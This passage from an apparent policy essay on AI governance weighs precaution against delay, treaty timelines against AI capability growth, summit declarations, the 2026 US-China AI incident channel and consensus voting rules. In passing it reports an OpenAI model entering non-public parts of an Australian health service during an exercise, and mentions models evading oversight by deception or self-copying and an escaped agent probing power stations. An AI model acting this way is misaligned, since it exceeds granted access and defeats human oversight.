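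The rule also treats c as a yearly cost that ends when the precaution does, but some effects of a precaution continue after it ends. A state that gives up its lead may never recover it, and an agency set up to police AI may remain after it is no longer needed.

### The value of waiting for information

Two 1974 papers, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, examined irreversible choices, such as building on a wilderness. They showed that people who expect to learn more will make such choices too readily if they consider only the average outcome. A reversible choice has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because it lets people act on what they learn later.

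Extinction is irreversible, so the argument supports precaution, but it also counts against permanent precautions. Suppose the threat has a 10% chance of being real. A real threat has a 5% chance of striking this year and will certainly strike eventually, unless people adopt a permanent safeguard that costs 60. A temporary precaution costs 2 and protects everyone for one year. The loss if the threat strikes is still 1,000. The table shows the average total cost of four policies.

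| Policy | Research settles within a year whether the threat is real | Research settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 100 | 100 |
| Adopt the permanent safeguard now | 60 | 60 |
| Wait a year unprotected, then decide | 10.7 | 64.7 |
| Take the temporary precaution for a year, then decide | 8 | 62 |

A government that only compared acting now with never acting would adopt the safeguard, because 60 is less than 100. If research will soon show whether the safeguard is needed, adopting it now is a very expensive mistake, since there is a 90% chance that nobody needs it. In that case, the temporary precaution is the best choice, ahead of both adopting the safeguard now and waiting unprotected. But if research settles nothing, every postponement adds to the total cost.

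The case for slowing AI development depends on what people would learn in the extra time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment research. Amodei heads a leading AI company and would benefit from a slowdown that bound his rivals, but a critic of the company could still accept his argument about learning.

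A year of research might show whether a monitoring method catches AI agents that hide what they do, but it probably won't settle whether AI threatens extinction. The sceptics and worried experts who searched for decisive questions in 2023 expected even the best one to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each side, by little more than a percentage point. The real situation lies somewhere between the table's two columns, which favours precautions that are easy to extend and possible to stop.

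### The precautionary principle

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, an environmental agreement from 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak version of the precautionary principle, because it rules out only one reason for delay. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, is a stronger version that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Aguirre's demand that companies guarantee a system's safety before they develop it applies this stronger version to AI.

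The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. Regulation creates its own risks, so a regulator who has to prove that a measure is harmless cannot adopt it. In AI policy, developing a powerful system might kill people, but halting its development might deprive patients of a cure. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, and because they fear a new loss more than they regret a benefit they never had.

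Defenders of the precautionary principle have narrowed it in response. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner confines it to cases in which people lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option gives them, and face an unacceptable worst outcome if they take the risk. AI arguably meets the first and last conditions. The second is disputed, since Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

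The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a consistency test in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A precaution fails if the version of the principle used to justify it would also forbid it because of its side effects. Compulsory incident reporting passes easily, because nobody has described a plausible way that reporting incidents could lead to extinction. A halt by only the most careful developer might fail if it gave a reckless developer the lead.

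Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle and has proposed his own principle for catastrophes, under which regulators give special attention to the worst outcomes but still count the costs of preventing them. This brings the two sides close together. Both would compare the dangers of acting and of waiting, and both would give extra weight to irreversible harm, though neither can say how much.

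### How fast treaties move, and how fast AI does

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that it expects an AI agent to complete half the time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put the horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. The table applies that rate to the time four treaties took.

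| Treaty | Formal talks began | Adopted or signed | In force | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 16 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 7 |
| UN climate convention | February 1991 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 10 |
| High Seas Treaty | September 2018 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 25 |

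Even in the time the Montreal Protocol took, counted from the start of formal talks, the length of tasks AI can complete would double seven times, growing more than a hundredfold. That count is favourable because it leaves out the years before those talks, though chemists had published their warning about the ozone layer in 1974. Other treaties never take effect, and the one banning all nuclear tests, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, is still not in force.

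Reaching political agreement on a treaty can take much longer than drafting it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain argued over the Partial Test Ban Treaty for almost five years, then finished the text in under two weeks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Drafting was quick once all three governments wanted the treaty and had dropped the issue that divided them most, inspections of underground tests.

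The comparison is only as reliable as the measure of AI progress. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in METR's January set had completion times from people who had done them. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer tasks, but its full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the same proportional increase in task length need not represent the same amount of progress.

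Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times what OpenAI's agents manage in the company's own research, and that the gap is growing. His data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), those agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

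If Naam is right, governments have more time than METR's trend suggests, but less than a typical treaty takes. Even on OpenAI's measure, which shows slower progress, success at two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, while the fastest treaty in the table took 25 months. The UN's scientific panel faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, because at METR's latest rate the time horizon grows about sevenfold in the ten months between the panel's preliminary report and its next one.

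### Ways of acting provisionally

Governments unwilling to sign a permanent treaty can agree to one with a sunset clause, which ends it on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. This reassures governments that fear a mistaken rule will last for ever, and it requires those who want to keep the rule to argue for it. The parties to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. But a sunset clause can also end a rule that is still needed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

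Scheduled reviews keep the measure in force while requiring the parties to reconsider it. The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but it also required a scientific assessment at least every four years from 1990. That year the parties agreed to phase out the chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. They could start with a modest limit because they had already arranged to revisit it. For AI, four years between reviews would be far too long. Reviews every six months, with extra ones after a serious incident, would be closer to the pace of change.

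Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, which saves the time between signing and ratification. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it said it would apply the treaty provisionally during the 30-day wait before its membership took effect. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for much longer, from 1948 until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995. But a government can usually leave a provisional arrangement quickly, and legislatures may resent commitments they have not approved.

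A treaty can leave details that will soon be outdated to a technical body. Diplomats would write the lasting duties into the treaty, such as a requirement that developers test models for the ability to evade shutdown. Specialists would then choose the tests and replace them when they no longer work for newer models. International civil aviation works roughly this way. The 1944 Chicago Convention sets out the main duties of states, and the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization updates the technical standards in its annexes. An AI body would need access to companies' unpublished models, and states would have to let it change a test without reopening the treaty, because delegation would save no time if every government had to approve every change.

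### The danger of haste

Acting quickly has its own risks, including false consensus, in which parties approve the same words but expect different conduct. In August 1928, fifteen states signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war. It took effect within a year, but the signatories had not agreed on what counted as self-defence. Japan, one of the fifteen, invaded Manchuria in 1931 and called its actions defensive. A hurried pledge to keep AI "under human control" could fail in the same way if one government means that a person can switch a system off and another means that a person approves each of its decisions.

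Rules written early can also rely on the wrong measure. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That definition does not count the computing power a model uses when it answers, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have made particularly large gains on complex reasoning by increasing it. Lawmakers anticipated this problem and required a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

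In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), discusses a newer proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree on limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A treaty that limited only this loss would leave developers free to improve their models in that stage.

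A third drawback of a halt is that people would lose benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year halt delayed cures by a year, and those cures would prevent 1% of these deaths, the halt would lead to 600,000 more deaths. With eight billion lives at stake and h at 5%, the break-even p is then only 0.15%. But if the cures would prevent half of all deaths, the halt would lead to 30 million more deaths and the break-even p would be 7.5%. Someone who thought the threat 5% likely to be real should then oppose the halt, unless they counted the future generations who would never live if humanity died out. Amodei's milder proposal, which slows progress without halting it, would lead to fewer of these deaths on either assumption.

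Emergency measures also give power to whoever runs them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when he called for a slower pace, and questions whether the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. Amodei's plan would also need governments to support coordination among companies and negotiate with rival states, but Karpf's worry applies to governments too. A state that licenses AI developers in an emergency could use the licences to reward its friends, and a sunset clause offers little protection if the same officials can renew their powers.

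Finally, an actor who feels there is no time to consult others may act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think it too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Although everyone in the group means well, the person with the most favourable view of publication decides for all of them.

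The risk grows with the number of actors. Suppose a step is harmful, and each actor, judging independently, has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that somebody takes the step is 10% with one actor, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The step could be the launch of a dangerous model by the most optimistic developer, or sabotage of a rival's data centre by the most frightened government. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position give weight to the group's judgement, for instance by talking to the others first or following a majority vote.

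Requiring everyone's permission would stop a lone actor from going ahead with a bad measure, but it would also let a single mistaken government block a good one. If each of ten governments has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a good measure, giving each a veto creates a 65% chance that at least one will block it.

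## Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

A government that can block an agreement may object to its stated reasons as well as its measures, so diplomats avoid some objections by leaving the reasons out. For example, a state worried about human extinction and a state worried only about hackers might both accept a duty to report AI incidents, as long as neither has to endorse the other's reasons.

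### Incompletely theorised agreement

People can agree on a measure while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement in a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans have a duty to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can vote for the same law even though they may never settle their philosophical differences. Sunstein thought such agreements also make defeat easier to bear, because the losers give up only one decision, not their principles.

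Diplomats used this method long before it had a name. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that members of a UNESCO group working on human rights in the 1940s said they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted to end a quarrel between researchers working on present harms, such as biased software, and those working on long-term dangers, including extinction. Both camps could, for instance, support protecting public debate from AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect elections and the second because a society that cannot agree on facts will respond badly to a catastrophe. Stix and Maas proposed that the camps cooperate on selected projects, and did not expect either to change its mind. But they were writing about colleagues who mostly wanted governments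 to do more. Agreement is harder between rival states, because a state that holds back can lose ground to one that does not.

The method works best for measures that require little sacrifice. A halt in development demands so much sacrifice that, by the break-even rule, only people who take the danger very seriously will accept it. The parties to a halt therefore have to agree on at least some of the reasons for it.

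These agreements tend to break when someone has to interpret them. The US Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973 with almost no opposition. Five years later the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected the snail darter, a small fish, and stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee. People who valued species for their own sake could welcome the ruling, but those who had supported the Act in the hope of new medicines had little reason to give up an expensive dam for a fish with no known use. Congress set up a committee that could grant exemptions, and when the committee refused to exempt the dam, Congress exempted it in 1979.

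The Act's supporters had not imagined that case, and their different reasons for supporting it led to different conclusions about what to do. AI will produce such cases faster than dams do, so an agreement without shared reasons needs either a precise list of what it covers or someone with the authority to decide.

### Trading one issue for another

Each party to an incompletely theorised agreement still needs its own reason to want the measure. If one has none, the others can offer it something else in return for its support, which negotiators call issue linkage.

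Suppose a duty to report AI incidents would leave a rich state 6 points better off and a poorer state 2 points worse off. Sharing computing power would leave the poorer state 5 points better off and the rich one 3 points worse off. If both states must consent, neither measure would pass on its own, because one state would lose from it. Together, the two measures would leave each state 3 points better off. But if the poorer state thinks the chance of receiving the computing power is below 40%, it expects to lose from the deal and should refuse.

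Linkage worked for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing countries replace the banned chemicals, and China and India, which had stayed out, joined over the next two years. A trade deal can also help win a country's consent. In 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help Russia's decision on the Kyoto climate protocol. Russia ratified the protocol that autumn, which brought it into force.

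Linking safety measures to other issues also makes them vulnerable to disputes over those issues. If a country accepts a reporting duty in exchange for access to advanced chips, a new export control gives it a reason to stop reporting.

### Ambiguity on purpose

Sunstein distinguished agreements on a specific outcome from incompletely specified agreements, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Diplomats often write the second kind, choosing words that each party can read in its own way.

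In 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text omits "the" before "territories", so Israel could read it as requiring withdrawal from some of them, and Arab governments as requiring withdrawal from all of them. A more precise text would probably not have passed, but more than half a century later governments still disagree about what this one requires.

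Translation can serve the same purpose. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text of their communiqué said that Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan, while the Chinese text used a verb closer to "recognises". Each government relied on its own version, and relations survived. The ambiguity lasted because neither side had to act on the disputed word every day. Such ambiguity is less likely to last in an alert system for AI incidents, because an official has to decide within hours whether an event counts as an incident.

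### What the main groups of states want

The American government's first concern is to stay ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Washington therefore believes that no outside body should be able to slow American companies down. The president objected even to governing the technology jointly with China (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). But Washington does accept diplomacy. After the September summit with China, White House science adviser Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, which "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*,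 2026). Stan adds that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for "globally applicable rules and standards" and for AI that stays under human control and benefits all countries, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He named no limit that Chinese developers would accept. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, which is partly a complaint about American chip controls. In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. These positions fit a sincere fear of losing control of AI, but they would also suit a country that is behind and wants rules to restrain the leader.

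European governments approach AI risk through law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, and its code of practice lists loss of control among those risks. European leaders believe public trust depends on binding rules, and access to their market gives them some influence over foreign companies. They also want their own AI industry. France announced large investments at the Paris summit, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's other duties. Nordic governments have pressed harder on extreme risk. The Finnish president's Call for Control and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 are both attempts to find partners outside a universal agreement.

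Many developing countries worry more about being left out. The UN advisers who proposed the scientific panel counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. A government whose universities can't get enough computing power may see a limit on frontier models as a rule that keeps rich countries ahead. These governments ask for computing power, training, data in their own languages and a say in decisions. They don't deny the danger. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the first summit declaration, which warned of catastrophe. But developing countries would suffer from an accident at a company they can't regulate, and so far they have received only a small share of AI's benefits.

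These positions leave room for a deal that exchanges access to AI for cooperation on safety. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, combined plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue with help for countries that lack AI capacity. But the financing was voluntary, so poorer states had little reason to count on it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits show what happened to the language on extreme risk as hosts looked for more signatures.

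| Summit text | Signatories | What it said about extreme risk | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None of the leading AI states |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Named dangerous abilities and promised work on thresholds | China |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Nothing about catastrophe | United States, United Kingdom |
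| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | Further study of security, and voluntary measures | None of the leading AI states |

The British government invited a fairly small group to the Bletchley Park summit and limited the agenda to frontier AI. The summit's declaration mentioned the problems of controlling AI systems and aligning them with human intentions, but required no specific action on them. Both the United States and China signed it.

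Ministers in Seoul were more precise, counting a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, as a severe risk. They also committed to identifying thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Chinese officials took part in the meeting, but China didn't sign. Companies made their own safety commitments at the same summit.

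The thresholds did not appear in the Paris Statement. France had widened the agenda to include jobs, the environment, competition and public services. The statement praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' commitments, but the only specific AI risk it promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

China and India signed the statement, but Britain and the United States did not, even though it left out catastrophe. The British government found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and he warned against excessive regulation. The two governments had opposite concerns, so a single text could hardly have satisfied both.

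India then organised its summit around access and development. The New Delhi Declaration included two voluntary measures, a charter for spreading AI more widely and a shared collection of tools for making it trustworthy. The United States, Britain and China all signed. Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit, but the United States could still sign because the declaration created nothing resembling it.

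Between Seoul and New Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled while the specific language on losing control disappeared. Four summits with different hosts are too few to show that one change caused the other, and American policy also changed between the second and third summits, when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. The summits also led to the International AI Safety Report and a network of government institutes that test models, which continued their work after diplomats had stopped writing about catastrophe in the declarations.

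### One week in September

These positions came into conflict during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. On Sunday the 20th, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. On Tuesday, President Trump rejected global regulation in his speech to the Assembly.

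On Wednesday the Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, including the heads of both companies involved in that summer's breach. A government can accept the reporting channels Altman requested there for reasons unrelated to extinction, but the licensing Bengio requested is much harder to justify to someone who does not share his fear. Washington and Beijing announced a channel three days later, though the briefing was probably not the cause, since the American proposal came before it.

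President Xi was at the White House by Thursday. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public remarks do not support Trump's claim about China, because Xi called for AI to remain under human control. ABC News reports that Altman and the heads of Meta and Nvidia attended the state dinner that evening. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because of how much they value AI in their rivalry.

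### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

The two governments published separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Super intelligence, or SI | AI |
| The forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
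| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Beijing's text uses "AI" throughout. When the leaders met again in November, Xi still spoke of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence, according to Xinhua's account in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

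This ambiguity looks harmless for now, because American officials use the new term for AI in general. But someone who wanted to avoid an obligation could read the term literally and claim that an accident with a model short of superintelligence did not count.

A more serious gap is that neither government has defined "incident." Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes noted that the staffing and the response to an alert were still undecided in mid-November.

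A recent case shows why the definition of an incident matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached records tied to individual patients. If the channel between the United States and China had existed, the United States would probably have had nothing to report under the American proposal, which defines an incident as a threat to national security. If an incident meant that a model had left the limits its developer set, the United States should have told China. If the harm had to reach one of the two countries, the event would not count, because it happened in Australia. The EU's AI Act uses another definition, based mainly on the damage done, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

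An alert without an agreed response may be dangerous. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the American and Chinese governments lack shared criteria, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack, as EconoTimes recounts. If an American official reported that an AI agent had escaped and was probing Chinese power stations, the official would need to convince a Chinese counterpart that nobody had sent it. The call may also go unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

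Chinese negotiators seem to have known that the agreement lacked specifics. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, reported that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specifics in November. They would need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to report. Bessent expected a broader exchange. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agreement did not list those subjects.

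It is unclear whether the November session took place. 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry gave neither a date nor the rank of those attending, and referred the question to the responsible department. By 17 November neither government had announced a separate date. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Xinhua's account of their meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's op-ed *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue only as scheduled for that month. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session, met quietly, or failed to hold the session as planned.

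The Shenzhen meeting produced more general language. Trump said in a television interview that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

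Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and, elsewhere, the launch of a "major military operation". Only the first version would clearly apply to a drone choosing a single target. Xinhua's account mentions only Xi's general call for human control, so China may understand the agreement in a third way.

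AI was also part of a larger bargain. The September statements covered tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal, supplies of rare earths and military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Nothing in them made the AI channel conditional on the rest, so they are weak evidence of linkage in the strict sense. But the same officials negotiate trade and AI, and a breakdown in one could easily interrupt the other. In one test of this so far, the United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, and they still discussed AI.

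### Whether vague agreements lead to firm ones

Scholars of international law disagree about the value of vague agreements. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that non-binding or imprecise commitments are easier to reach, let states learn before they bind themselves, and sometimes lead to harder law. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often keep their agreements because the agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. On that view, a long series of signed agreements may show only that diplomats have avoided the hard questions.

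The Cold War hotline is the most encouraging precedent for the US-China channel. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963 without listing the events that required its use. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of certain accidents, such as an unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres for exchanging notifications. It therefore took them eight years to agree on triggers and 24 to agree on staffing. AI developers may build several generations of models in eight years.

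Ozone diplomacy moved faster. The 1985 Vienna Convention set no limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but when governments adopted it, they also arranged talks on a protocol that would. The Montreal Protocol added those limits 30 months after the convention.

A plan isn't enough by itself. The ministers in Seoul promised to work on thresholds and aimed to have proposals by the Paris summit, but then they dropped the subject. The summits had no permanent body to follow up on the promise, and each new host could choose a different agenda. There was no firm rule for the Paris text to replace, but the text let governments announce progress on AI without returning to the question of thresholds.

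It is hard to prove that a weaker text took the place of a stronger one, since nobody can observe what governments would have done without it. In the American case, a firmer alternative was probably not available, because an administration that rejects every form of global governance wouldn't have signed a licensing treaty in September even if the incident channel had not been on offer. Even an undefined channel is better than no contact at all. The danger is greater where governments were already prepared to do more, as they seem to have been in Seoul.

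In a Caixin op-ed, Gilad Abiri treats the channel as a first step. He argues that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Comparing testing practices, as Bessent wants to do, would be a move in that direction. But it is far from requiring those practices, and Trump's public statements suggest he is unlikely to support a requirement.

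In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi have since extended that principle to other military decisions. Neither promise included a way to check compliance.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreed list of reportable incidents, with named officials on both sides, would be good evidence that the September agreement is becoming firmer. The presidents could agree to this without saying how likely they think extinction is.

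## How a consensus rule lets one state stop the rest

Two presidents can agree on a list of AI incidents on their own, but agreement among many states is harder, especially in bodies that decide by consensus, where a single objection blocks a text. In November 2026, 128 states met in Geneva under that rule to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and most did not get the decision they wanted.

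### What it costs to need everyone

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared decision rules by two costs that each member faces. The first is harm from decisions the others make over its objection, which becomes less likely as more votes are required and impossible when every vote is required. The second is the time and effort of reaching a decision, which climbs steeply near unanimity because the last few members know the rest need their votes. The best rule has the lowest total cost. The table uses invented figures for a body with 100 members.

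| Votes needed | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching a decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 67 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| 90 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

This body should require 90 votes. But if it deals with a danger that grows during the talks, delay adds to the burden of reaching every decision. If that burden doubles, requiring 67 votes gives the lowest total of the four rules, at 34, and the total for unanimity rises to 120.

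Buchanan and Tullock concentrated on the harm a member suffers from decisions it opposed. In a 1969 paper, the political scientist Douglas Rae also counted the harm a member suffers when the group fails to take a decision it wanted. He concluded that a member who expects to support and oppose proposals equally often, and minds both harms equally, does best under simple majority rule. A government that fears extinction minds inaction more, so it should want precautions to require even less than a majority, while a government with a lead in AI to protect has more to fear from being overruled and will want a veto.

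### The arithmetic of 128 parties

Suppose each of 128 parties has a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is only 28% (0.99^128). If each party's chance were 99.9%, the chance that all accept would be 88%. Under majority rule, a text would pass about 99% of the time even if each party had only a 60% chance of accepting it.

| Number of parties | Each accepts with probability 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
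|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 7 | 48% | 93% | 99% |
| 65 | 0.1% | 52% | 94% |
| 128 | Below 0.001% | 28% | 88% |
| 193 | Below 0.001% | 14% | 82% |

Allied governments tend to object together rather than independently, which makes consensus more likely. If the 128 parties formed eight blocs that each decided as one and accepted with probability 0.99, the chance of consensus would be 92%.

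Governments also differ in how willing they are to accept a text. Suppose that 126 parties are certain to accept and the other two each have a 30% chance of accepting. The average chance of acceptance is still about 99%, but the chance of consensus is 9% if the two decide independently and 30% if they always make the same choice. Broad support for a text is therefore a poor guide to its chances, which depend almost entirely on the most reluctant states.

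Whether a government objects also depends on what other governments do. A government that dislikes a text may keep quiet if it expects another to block it, so the states that object openly may be only some of those opposed. But a government that is the only one objecting may give way to avoid blame. Delegates can also rewrite a text until it passes, which is why consensus bodies can produce agreements every year without producing strong ones.

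### How the least willing party sets the terms

The political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their wishes move further apart. But adding a veto player whose wishes lie between those of the others makes no difference.

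Suppose possible texts range from 0 (no new rules) to 10 (a complete ban), and each government accepts any text at least as close to its ideal as 0 is. A government whose ideal is 2 will accept anything up to 4. If every other government's ideal is 6 or more, they will all accept 4 too, because they prefer it to no new rules, so 4 is the strongest text that can pass. The result is the same whether there are two governments or 128. Under majority rule, 127 governments with ideals of 6 or more could outvote the reluctant one and adopt at least a 6.

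The reluctant government also has an advantage in bargaining. It prefers a 2 to a 4 and loses little if the talks fail, while the others lose a lot. It can claim that 2 is the most it can accept, and nobody can check. If the others offer side payments, the sums can become very large. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each of 127 governments and leaves the 128th worse off by 5. Under majority rule, the 128th gets no compensation, but with a veto it can demand anything from 5 to 1,270, the others' entire gain.

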